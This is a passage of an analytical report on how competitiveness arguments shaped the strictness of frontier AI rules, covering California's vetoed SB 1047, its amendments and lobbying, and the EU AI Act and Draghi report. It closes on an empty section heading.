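# Competitiveness pressure and the strictness of frontier AI rules in California and the European Union

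## How large markets set rules for others

Frontier AI rules are laws for the companies that develop the most capable general AI models. California and the European Union wrote two of the first. California's legislature passed a demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The state enacted a lighter law, SB 53, in its place in 2025. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 and had delayed part of it by July 2026. In both places, critics of strict rules made the competitiveness argument, which holds that a government must loosen its rules or lose firms, investment and its technological lead to rivals.

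Decisions about how strict to make frontier AI rules in California and the European Union affect people elsewhere. A developer that sells one model worldwide may find it cheaper to follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere than to run a separate operation for each country. Scholars have described this process for cars, chemicals and personal data since the 1990s. It depends on several conditions, including continued support for strict rules in the large market.

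### What the laws cover

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers usually set a compute threshold, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model above which a law applies. California's threshold is 10^26 operations and the European Union's is 10^25, so the European rules cover some models that California's do not. Under the EU's AI Act, the models subject to the heaviest duties are called general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. High-risk AI systems are a separate category in the same law, defined by uses such as hiring, credit and medical devices.

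A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. Much of what frontier laws require is writing, publishing and following one.

### The California effect and its opposite

The political scientist David Vogel described the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995), which disputed the common belief that free trade weakens health, safety and environmental rules. Vogel and Kagan explain the mechanism in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (2002). When a large, rich market adopts strict standards, firms elsewhere must meet them to sell there. Once those firms have paid to comply, they have a reason to want the same standards at home, because uniform products are cheaper to make and domestic rivals that never exported would have to bear the same cost. The exporters therefore lobby for stricter laws, often alongside environmental groups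 with different motives.

In the opposite process, jurisdictions that compete for firms or investment successively loosen their rules. Scholars call this a Delaware effect or, more generally, a race to the bottom. A US company can incorporate in any state and do business in all of them, so states relaxed their company law to compete for incorporation fees, a competition that Delaware won.

Vogel and Kagan concluded that the California effect is most likely where the strict market is large, its rules are much stricter than those of its trading partners, and compliance costs little compared with the value of access to its customers. They added that the effect is stronger for rules about products than for rules about how firms make them. In an example they take from Fritz Scharpf, steel from a dirty furnace is indistinguishable from steel from a clean one, so the buyer's country has little influence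 over how the steel is made.

AI rules may meet that last condition even though safety frameworks and risk assessments govern how a product is made rather than the product itself. A developer trains a frontier model once and sells the result in many countries. If a required test leads the developer to retrain the model or restrict what it can do, customers everywhere may get the changed model. A duty to send a report to one regulator does not have this effect.

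The evidence from older industries is mixed. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, a statistical study of the car trade, reported results consistent with the effect in developing countries that export cars and parts to stricter markets. In *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, Fredriksson and Millimet (2002) studied pollution control costs across US states from 1977 to 1994 and found at best a minor role for California, so its leadership on cars did not extend to environmental policy in general.

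### Bradford's five conditions

*The Brussels Effect*, by the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2012), applies the California effect to the European Union, with the Union as the large market. Her main addition was a list of conditions for the effect, which *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) explains with cases. She expanded the idea into a book in 2020.

Whether a strict market can set rules for others depends first on its size, measured by how much a firm sells there compared with what it could sell elsewhere. American carmakers sold virtually no cars in Europe, so the Union's rules on recyclable parts and toxic metals hardly affected them. Japanese and Korean makers had a strong presence there and adjusted. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, put the Union's share of the world AI market at 15% or more. The United Kingdom has leading AI researchers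 and a leading laboratory, but Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, judge that it lacks the Union's power to shape markets.

A large market also needs regulatory capacity, meaning officials who understand the industry and can punish violations. Large fines in law do not guarantee enforcement. Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), allows fines of up to 4% of a company's annual turnover. Yet Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2021 finding by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland, where several of the largest American technology firms have their European headquarters, remained unresolved.

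Strict standards are the third condition. If the large market demands no more than other places do, firms have nothing extra to carry abroad.

Fourth, the rules must apply to something that cannot easily move. Bradford expects product rules to spread to other markets because consumers stay where they are, but she expects high corporate taxes to drive companies out because capital can leave. California's AI laws meet this condition. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) points out that they apply based on where users are. SB 942, a law on AI-generated content, covers systems publicly accessible in California with more than a million monthly users, wherever the company is based. A developer cannot escape such a law by moving its head office to Texas. Laboratories and start-ups can still move, however, and a legislator who fears losing them may loosen a rule even though leaving would not exempt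 them from it.

The fifth condition is that a company cannot split its product by market, or would gain too little from doing so. Sometimes the law prevents a split. When the Union blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the deal ended worldwide, although American authorities had cleared it. More often, splitting costs too much. Dow Chemical made all its production comply with European chemicals law, wherever it sold the goods. By contrast, region codes let DVD distributors treat each market separately at little expense.

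For AI, Siegmann and Anderljung restate this condition in terms of where in the production process the two versions split, which they call forking. A rule about training data requires an early fork, so the developer must either train a second model or give everyone the compliant one. A rule that a chatbot must identify itself as a machine requires only a late fork, a line of text shown to some users. Tesla made a late fork when it used a software update to reduce its driver-assistance features in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

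### Firms' conduct and copied laws

A large market's strict rules can spread de facto, when firms follow them elsewhere without being legally required to, or de jure, when other legislatures pass similar rules. Both happened with the GDPR. Siegmann and Anderljung report that 58% of popular websites offered American users the GDPR's rights to erase their data and to take it elsewhere, and that six countries, including Japan and Argentina, had adopted similar rules.

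Bradford argues that firms first adjust to a large market's rules, then lobby their own governments to bind their competitors to the same rules. But lawmakers can also copy a law for their own reasons, such as saving the work of drafting one. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, describes how New York and Illinois followed California's frontier law with laws that share its scope and definitions. The Center also expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, but that forecast needs separate evidence.

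A country can also copy a law without its strict parts. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA, found few imitators of the AI Act. South Korea adopted the Act's language on risk and transparency but dropped its demanding pre-launch checks. Korean fines are capped at about €21,000, while the European maximum is 7% of worldwide turnover.

Firms' reasons for complying affect how long they will continue to comply. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, object that Bradford mistakes compliance for agreement with European values, when companies such as Meta and Google were trying to avoid fines and exclusion from the market. If they are right, firms will have little reason to keep complying once the legal threat weakens. Bradford's own account is consistent with this, since she writes that foreign firms would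 often have preferred a different rule.

### Strictness as a political choice

Bradford distinguishes the conditions governments mostly inherit, such as the size of their market and the economics of making different versions of a product for different markets, from those they choose, such as whether to fund a capable regulator and how strict to make the rules. She regards strictness as more clearly a political choice than regulatory capacity.

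Governments have reversed that choice before. Until the 1980s, in Bradford's account, the United States set the world's norms in consumer and environmental protection, and European firms adjusted to them. The roles then switched, although the American market was still enormous. Siegmann and Anderljung, drawing on Vogel, attribute the switch to political changes: public demand for risk regulation grew in Europe and fell in America, the subject became partisan in America, and American agencies had to meet a higher standard of proof before acting. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, warned that Europe's willingness to write strict rules could also weaken, citing populist parties and the return of powers to member states.

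In a study of financial rules that Vogel and Kagan summarise, Beth Simmons argued that powerful jurisdictions are unlikely to withdraw rules they believe serve their interests merely because others do not copy them. This contradicts the competitiveness argument, which holds that even a large market cannot sustain such rules alone.

Research on the race to the bottom mostly supports Simmons. The studies that Vogel and Kagan reviewed found that environmental rules had little effect on where firms located, partly because compliance cost most firms little. This evidence concerns factories, and a young industry with mobile staff and investors might behave differently. Vogel and Kagan also raise the possibility of "political drag", in which governments hold back from rules their citizens want because they fear losing competitiveness, even where the fear is unfounded. This fear can therefore lead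 lawmakers to loosen a law even when no firm has left. Explaining such a change requires knowing what lawmakers believed as well as what firms did.

When one market loosens its rules, a race to the bottom begins only if rivals loosen theirs in response. States can also settle on rules between the strictest and the loosest. *The Race to the Middle* (2025), a law review article, argues that American states often converge on mainstream rules, partly because companies ask for familiar ones and partly because mainstream rules are less likely to provoke federal intervention.

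### A developer's choice, with invented numbers

Siegmann and Anderljung break the firm's side of the matter into two decisions. Is the strict market worth staying in? If so, should the firm sell the compliant product elsewhere too? The firm will sell it everywhere when

*R(c) − V(c) > R(n) − V(n) − F − D*

where every term concerns sales outside the strict market. *R(c)* and *R(n)* are the revenues from the compliant and the non-compliant product, and *V(c)* and *V(n)* are the running costs of compliance for each. *F* is the fixed cost of meeting other places' rules separately, and *D* is the cost of duplication, of keeping two versions going. The fixed cost of meeting the strict rule does not appear, because the firm has already paid it in order to stay.

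Suppose a developer earns $400 million a year, before safety costs, in a large market. It also sells its model in the rest of the world, where the law requires only a light safety process and customers pay the same whichever process the model went through. All figures are invented and are in millions of dollars for the first year.

| Safety process | Set-up | Running cost in the large market | Running cost in the rest of the world |
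|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| Middle | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| Light | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Running two processes side by side costs another 20. The large market at first requires the strict process, then later loosens its law to require only the middle one.

| Large market's law | One process everywhere | Two processes | Process used in the rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 30 + 12 + 12 = 54 | (30 + 12) + (4 + 3) + 20 = 69 | Strict |
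| Middle | 18 + 6 + 6 = 30 | (18 + 6) + (4 + 3) + 20 = 51 | Middle |

The developer stays in the large market because leaving would save at most 47, the difference between 54 and the 7 that a light process elsewhere would cost, and would give up 400. It uses one process for the whole world, which costs 54, because running separate processes would cost 69. When the large market loosens its law, a single process is still cheaper, but the developer now chooses the middle one. Customers in the rest of the world then get less protection, although their own laws have not changed, because the developer still applies the large market's standard everywhere.

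The result changes if the strict process delays releases and loses the developer more than 15 in sales elsewhere. Running two processes then becomes cheaper, and the developer follows the strict level only at home. The same happens if splitting is cheap. With a late fork and a duplication cost of only 2, two processes cost 51 under the strict law, against 54 for one. Under the middle law, two would cost 33 and one would cost 30, so the developer would use the middle process everywhere. This is the best case for moderation, because a milder rule can affect more markets, but it holds only where the developer would not have applied the strict rule abroad.

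The saving also depends on timing. The looser law saves the developer 24 if it has not built anything yet. If it has already spent the 30 on setting up the strict process, and can trim that process without new set-up costs, it saves only the 12 in running costs. Firms therefore keep fewer of a rule's strict practices when lawmakers loosen it before it takes effect than when they loosen it afterwards.

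Suppose a smaller state copied the strict law and keeps it when the large market loosens its own. To go on selling there, the developer would have to keep the strict process everywhere, which costs 24 more than the middle one, or build a separate process for that state, which costs even more. If the state brings in less than 24 in profit, the developer does better to leave. Several such states together might bring in enough profit to make staying worthwhile. *Curbing Emissions*, a formal model of California's car standards beside looser federal ones, finds the same range of outcomes: a firm sells one product in both markets, sells a different product in each, or serves only one of them.

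### Five measures of dilution

Stringency is how demanding a rule is. A drop from "strict" to "middle" is harder to see in a statute than in a table, so this report uses five measures of stringency: coverage (who is subject to the law), duties (what they must do), checking (who verifies that they do it), penalties and liability (the consequences of a breach), and timing (when the law applies). Dilution is a fall on one or more of these measures between one version of a rule and the next. The sections below use the same measures to compare bills and laws.

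The five elements of strictness can change separately. Raising a compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would exempt every model in between without changing any duty. Replacing an independent audit with a developer's own declaration would leave the duties and fines the same but make breaches harder to find. Checking also depends on resources. For the original AI Act proposal, the European Commission estimated that enforcement would take between 1 and 25 extra staff per member state, which critics thought far too few. One law may be stricter on duties and another on penalties, and Bradford notes that a firm unable to separate its markets may end up following a combination stricter than either.

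Delays, cuts and redesigns all reduce a developer's burden in some respect, and political argument tends to treat them as the same. A delay changes timing but not the other four measures. In the invented example, delaying the strict law by one year would let the developer run the light process everywhere that year at a cost of 10 instead of 54, with the full cost applying the following year. The delay does real harm if the risk materializes during that year, and it gives opponents time to seek a permanent change. A cut removes a duty, check or penalty without replacing it, so the developer saves every year until a legislature acts again.

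A redesign pursues the same aim in a different way, and whether it weakens the rule depends on the details. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act required the data used to train high-risk systems to be "free of errors and complete". Siegmann and Anderljung call this nearly impossible on an ordinary reading, and a later text from the French presidency of the EU Council replaced it with a weaker version that developers could meet. This reduced developers' duties on paper but made enforcement more practical, because a regulator faced with an impossible duty must punish either every developer or none.

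## California's first bill, SB 1047, and its veto (2024)

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, outlined a bill on the most capable AI models in September 2023 and introduced it as SB 1047 in February 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September. Congress had passed no similar law, so Brice (2024) judged in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that the bill would have set a de facto national standard.

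### What the final bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) would have taken on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset both compute thresholds each year, but the dollar amounts could change only with inflation. Small companies would therefore have stayed outside the law even if the agency had lowered the compute thresholds. Some powerful models would also have stayed outside it once cheaper computing brought the cost of 10^26 operations below $100 million.

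The developer's duties concerned "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

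Before training began, the bill would have required the developer to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol, the bill's term for a safety framework. The protocol had to describe the developer's tests and the conditions for a shutdown in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full one on request. The shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled, so a company that had released its model for public download would not have had to shut down copies on other people's machines.

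Before release, the bill would have required the developer to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model or put it to use internally. Reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law, is the care a reasonable person would take in the same position. To judge this, a court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of companies with similar models. One company's better practices could therefore have raised the legal standard for its rivals.

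From 1 January 2026, SB 1047 would have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. A senior officer would have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance. The developer would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about any safety incident, such as the theft of a model or the failure of its controls, that made a critical harm more likely. The bill would also have protected employees from retaliation for taking concerns to the attorney general or the state labor commissioner, even about a model too small for the bill's other rules to cover.

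The bill would also have required companies that rent out computing power from large clusters to identify any customer who bought enough to train a covered model, assess whether the customer meant to train one, keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's work. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the agency's thresholds, audit rules and safety guidance. The board would have had seats for experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, as well as for industry and open-source developers.

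The attorney general could have sued for up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model that only just met the $100 million test, the maximum would have been about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. These penalties would have applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that skipped its audit without causing such harm or threat would have faced no fine, although the attorney general could have asked a court to order compliance.

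### The August amendments

The limit on fines was new. Wiener had already amended the bill several times, partly for open-source developers, before the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed it on 15 August with many further changes. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes those changes for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill.

Many of the changes answered requests from Anthropic, an AI developer in San Francisco. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) had said that it did not support the bill as written but would if lawmakers made all of its proposed changes. The company objected mainly to enforcement before any harm had occurred. It argued that safety testing was so new that officials might well demand the wrong measures. Anthropic had spent months drafting its own safety framework, yet its staff found many ambiguities when they first applied it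 to a product launch. The company proposed that the state require each developer to publish a safety protocol but let the developer decide its contents. The state would punish false statements about the protocol, and a developer would share liability for a catastrophe if its poor protocol had contributed to it.

| Provision | Before 15 August | Final bill | Anthropic's request in July |
|---|---|---|---|
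| Standard of care | "Reasonable assurance" | Reasonable care | Reasonable care, judged partly by the protocol |
| Fines on developers | Possible without harm | Only after harm or under an imminent threat | Little enforcement before harm |
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | Existing agency, under the Board of Frontier Models | No new regulator |
| Compliance statement | Under penalty of perjury | No new criminal liability | No mention of perjury |
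| Safety protocol | Sent to the regulator | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions |
| Uniform price lists for models and computing | Compulsory | Dropped | Dropped |
| Fine-tuning threshold | 3 × 10^25 operations | The same, plus a cost above $10 million | $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater |
| State rules for auditors | Voluntary guidance | Binding regulations | No request |
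| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Checks on cloud customers | Compulsory | Compulsory | Dropped |

The amendments weakened the bill's penalties most. They also weakened state oversight by dropping a specialist regulator, but they gave the public the right to read the protocols and made auditors follow binding rules. Others besides Anthropic had asked for changes. Start-ups and larger companies had objected to the pricing rule, and open-source developers wanted protection for people who adapt existing models. Wiener told Zeff (2024) that he believed the amendments met the industry's core concerns (*California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*).

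In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) placed the new text halfway between the original bill and its own version and concluded that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still worried that state rules for auditors could be used to enforce officials' views on safety before any harm had occurred, because auditors had to check every duty in the bill, including the open-ended duty of reasonable care. He nevertheless called the burden of compliance feasible. Since the bill would have covered Anthropic, his assessment counts against the claim that it was unworkable for leading laboratories. However, Anthropic already had a safety framework, and a competitor without one would have had to spend more to comply. Amodei also warned against relying on transparency alone, because a company could then publish very weak safety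 practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval.

The amendments weakened the bill but did not reduce opposition in the Senate, which rose from one vote to nine. The Senate had passed the stricter version in May by 32 votes to 1. In August, Senator Scott Wiener's office reported an Assembly vote of 49 to 15 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and a final Senate vote of 29 to 9 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. An encyclopedia entry, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, gives these votes as 48 to 16 and 30 to 9.

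### The campaign against the bill

Opponents predicted that the bill would drive AI companies out of California. Google wrote to lawmakers that the state would become one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). OpenAI (2024) expected engineers and entrepreneurs to leave. The consultancy Encina Advisors concluded that substantial parts of the state's AI industry would close or move. The California Chamber of Commerce publicized that finding in *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* (2024), a week before the Assembly vote.

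Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of the Bay Area in Congress, wrote in a letter of 7 August that companies might incorporate elsewhere or decline to release models in California (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She pointed out that Meta had just withheld an advanced model from Europe because of European rules.

In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) answered that the bill's duties applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was based, so moving would help only a company willing to give up the world's fifth-largest economy. He added that people had also predicted companies would leave over California's 2018 data privacy law, and that this had not happened.

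The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) disputed Wiener's reading of the bill. It argued that developers could escape the bill by leaving California, because the bill had no clause tying its duties to business in the state and courts presume that a state's laws apply only within its borders. The final text does lack such a clause, and it defines a developer as whoever trains the model. Bradford's condition that a rule attach to something that cannot easily move was met if the bill depended on where a developer's customers were, as Wiener held, but not if it depended on where the laboratories were, as the firm held. Because of the veto, no court decided the point. The firm also argued that the bill placed an unconstitutional burden on trade between states, which is harder to maintain if developers could avoid that burden by leaving California. Lofgren's remark about incorporation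 fits neither reading, since a company can incorporate in another state without moving its staff or losing its customers. Her warning about withheld models was more realistic, because Meta had already shown that a company might withhold them.

Start-ups were prominent in the campaign against the bill, although few could afford to build a model it covered. More than 130 founders signed a letter with the start-up incubator Y Combinator saying that vague language in the bill could "kill California tech" and that developers might go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Wiener replied that people risked prosecution only if they lied to the state about a model. The August amendments then removed the perjury clause.

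SB 1047 covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. Andreessen Horowitz argued that the $100 million test offered little protection because many AI start-ups had raised more than that to pay for training, but the test counted only the computing for a single model. The firm also pointed out that at least three existing models exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations. That was the threshold for fine-tuning a model the bill already covered, and Google, Meta and OpenAI had trained these three from scratch. The firm's stronger argument was that the bill would have reached more companies over time because training runs were growing about fourfold a year.

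The objection about open models, which anyone can download and modify, had more substance. The developer of a closed model can monitor how customers use it and withdraw it if something goes wrong, but once a model is published, other people can retrain it and remove its safeguards. SB 1047 required both kinds of developer to consider what modified copies might do and forbade release if the risk was unreasonable. This duty was therefore a heavier burden on companies such as Meta, which published its Llama models. Rob Sherman, a Meta executive, called these obligations "unrealistic" in a letter quoted in the Washington Examiner article *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

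The final bill eased the problem by holding the original developer responsible only for harm that its own model had caused or materially enabled. It also passed the duties on to anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organizations that support open-source AI, endorsed the bill's goals on 8 August but asked for more changes. After the veto, Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, told Roll Call (*Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill*, 2024) that the bill would probably have shut out companies, universities and nonprofits that build on open models. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year.

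Opponents also argued that the bill threatened the country's lead over China and asked California to leave the regulation of frontier models to the federal government. OpenAI argued that a single set of federal rules would serve national security and competitiveness better than a patchwork of state laws. Wiener responded that the company had not criticized a single provision of his bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). OpenAI had indeed objected to who would regulate and said little about what the rules should contain. Wiener and Amodei both doubted that Congress would act in time.

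The federal argument carried weight with Democrats because members of their own party were making it. Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Newsom on 15 August asking for a veto, which they acknowledged was an unusual step. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed the bill. Four days after the letter, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) welcomed the amendments but still opposed the bill. They recalled defending California's privacy laws and its special powers over air pollution, the origin of the California effect, against attempts in Congress to override them, but they thought the state should defer to federal lawmakers on AI. They also argued that nobody yet had reliable methods for measuring the risks in question, a reason that had little to do with competitiveness.

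Supporters thought the bill modest. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and noted that it required no license (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*). Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also backed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that year and accused it of breaching its own safety procedures, valued the bill's whistleblower protections. Few opponents attacked those protections. Lofgren supported them, along with the bill's plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, and the large technology companies hardly mentioned the protections in their letters.

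Critics of SB 1047 cited Europe as a warning throughout the debate. In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, eight business and policy groups urged California not to follow Europe's "tech-skeptical lead" and complained that some of the bill's mandates went beyond the AI Act. The bill's coverage was narrower than the Act's, however, because its compute threshold was higher.

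### The veto message

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that SB 1047 regulated models by size rather than risk. The bill covered models based on the cost and amount of their computing, but he wrote that smaller, more specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so. Regulating only the largest models, he argued, could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill did not account for where a model was used, whether it made critical decisions or whether it handled sensitive data, and so imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing.

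The first two complaints call for opposite remedies. The law should cover more models if small ones are as dangerous as large ones, but it should cover less if it burdens harmless functions. SB 1047 also used a model's size only to determine which developers had duties. The risk found in testing determined whether they could release the model, although even a harmless large model would have needed a protocol and an audit.

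Newsom preferred to look at the setting in which people use a model. This approach suits harms such as a biased hiring decision better than the harms in SB 1047, because someone who wants help with a pathogen can ask a chatbot that its developer released for everyday tasks. His demand for evidence was a stronger objection, which Lofgren had already raised in August. Even Anthropic described methods for reducing catastrophic risk as unsettled research.

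Newsom accepted much of Wiener's case. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe to act, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences. He also rejected the main argument of OpenAI and the members of Congress, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did not act.

Newsom said little about competitiveness in his veto message. He opened by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and gave this as a reason to take regulation seriously. He warned that the bill's focus on large models might curtail innovation that served the public, and ended by saying that the state must not "unnecessarily" thwart the technology's promise. He did not mention start-ups, open models, China or companies leaving the state.

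### How far competitiveness explains the veto

Newsom had made the competitiveness argument before the veto. In May he told an AI symposium that overregulation could put the state "in a perilous position". Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) reported that on 17 September, at a Salesforce conference in San Francisco, he spoke of California's dominance in AI and said "I don't want to lose that". He added that signing the wrong bills over a few years could do profound damage to the state's competitiveness. The law firm Covington & Burling recorded that he was particularly worried about a chilling effect on open-source developers. The September remarks are the best evidence that competitiveness influenced him, because he made them while discussing SB 1047, less than two weeks before the veto.

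The evidence that money and friendships influenced Newsom is weaker. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reported that Facebook and Google had together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in the first half of the year, but that sum covered dozens of other policies. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign to defeat a recall. Yet in 2024 he also signed limits on addictive social media feeds for children despite opposition from two technology trade groups, and he approved 17 AI laws in the same session. These laws show that he was willing to oppose the industry, but not that he was indifferent to California's lead, because laws on deepfakes and children's feeds do not govern how a laboratory builds its models.

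Todd O'Boyle, of the trade group Chamber of Progress, suggested that one reason for the governor's caution was that the technology sector helps pay for the state's budget and social programs. A governor could worry about losing that revenue even if no company asked him to and he wasn't trying to do donors a favor.

The wording of the veto message gives some support to Newsom's stated grounds. He wrote of the need to "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", the exact phrase Lofgren used in her letter of 7 August. This may be a coincidence, but it suggests that her argument about evidence had reached his office. Her letter also argued from competitiveness, so the shared phrase cannot show which of her points persuaded him. Newsom did not generally keep economic concerns out of his vetoes. The day before, when he rejected a bill that would have required human operators in autonomous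 trucks, he wrote openly about protecting California's place as a leader in innovation.

Governor Newsom's later conduct casts doubt on his objection that SB 1047 selected models by size. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but placed lighter duties on developers. If that objection had been decisive, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. The weight of SB 1047's duties therefore probably mattered more to him than how it selected models. He may have opposed heavy duties because he feared they would hurt the industry or because he doubted that anyone knew which duties worked.

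Both sides read the veto as a choice about growth. The investor Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz thanked Newsom for siding with economic growth over "safetyism". Teri Olle, whose organization co-sponsored the bill, blamed the power of a rich industry. Both could have said this without knowing Newsom's reasons. His own remarks in September make it likely that concern for California's lead was one cause of the veto, perhaps a large one, but they do not establish that he would have signed the bill otherwise. The concern was about the future, as in the "political drag" that Vogel and Kagan describe. Opponents had given him forecasts and the example of Meta in Europe, but could not name a developer that had left California because of SB 1047.

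## The Draghi report and the competitiveness argument (2024)

In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Mario Draghi published *The future of European competitiveness*, a report on why the European economy was falling behind. The European Commission had asked Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and former prime minister of Italy, to write it. The report covers subjects including energy, defense and medicines, and AI regulation takes up only a small part of it. Within weeks, the Washington think tank ITIF was citing it as a reason to rethink the AI Act.

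### What Draghi wrote about AI

Draghi traced much of Europe's productivity gap with the United States to digital technology. Labor productivity in the EU rose from 22% of the American level in 1945 to 95% in 1995, then fell back below 80%. Excluding the tech sector, he calculated, European productivity had grown about as fast as American productivity over the previous twenty years.

The EU was far behind the United States in AI. In the second part of *The future of European competitiveness*, Draghi reported that 73% of the foundation models (large general models that developers adapt to many uses) developed since 2017 came from the United States and 15% from China. In 2023, venture capital investment in AI was about $8 billion in the EU, $15 billion in China and $68 billion in the United States. 11% of European companies used AI, against a target of 75% for 2030.

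Draghi blamed regulation for part of this. He wrote that the EU had around 100 technology laws, citing a count by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, and that more than 270 regulators were active in digital networks. He argued that many of these laws dictate business practices in advance to avert harms that may never occur. His example was the AI Act's compute threshold, which some of the best models already exceeded. The European Commission says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, so those models are supposed to exceed it.

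Draghi called the aims of the AI Act and the GDPR "commendable" but warned that the laws' complexity and overlaps could hold back European developers. He wrote that the EU faced an "unavoidable trade-off" between stronger safeguards in advance and lighter rules that encourage investment. In the same sentence he asked for lighter rules "without lowering consumer standards", which would make the trade-off smaller. The Italian news agency ANSA (2024) judged that his most pointed criticism was of these two laws.

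Draghi's evidence about the amount of regulation is weaker than his evidence about the technology gap. He compared some 13,000 acts that the EU passed between 2019 and 2024 with about 3,500 pieces of US federal legislation and 2,000 federal resolutions. About 10,000 of the EU acts were implementing measures and other secondary acts. The EU passed fewer than 3,000 legislative acts, so on a closer comparison it legislated less than Congress did. Draghi acknowledged that differences between the legal systems prevented a direct comparison, and that few studies compare the total burden of regulation across countries.

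His chapter on computing and AI made seven proposals, including more public computing power, support for AI in ten industries, and common rules for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. He asked for the AI Act to be simplified, particularly for small firms, to overlap less with the GDPR, and to be reviewed about every three years. Elsewhere he proposed excluding small and medium-sized firms from rules that only large companies can follow.

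None of the seven proposals would have raised the compute threshold or removed the duties on general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Draghi hoped simpler rules would ensure that European companies were "not penalised in the development and adoption of frontier AI", but the chapter did not estimate what the AI Act would cost a frontier developer or name any that had left Europe because of it. Draghi attributed the weakness of Europe's model developers, such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha, to a shortage of European capital.

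A year later Draghi made the distinction himself. In *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, Draghi (2025) said that the Act's first bans had taken effect without major complications and that codes of practice had clarified developers' responsibilities. He asked the EU to pause only the next stage, the rules for high-risk AI systems. He also wanted enforcement to rest on assessment after the fact, based on a model's real capabilities and "demonstrated risks". This could be a large change for frontier models. Regulators would have to wait if a risk counts as demonstrated only once the model has caused harm, but they could still act before release if a bad result in a developer's own tests is enough.

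### Four premises

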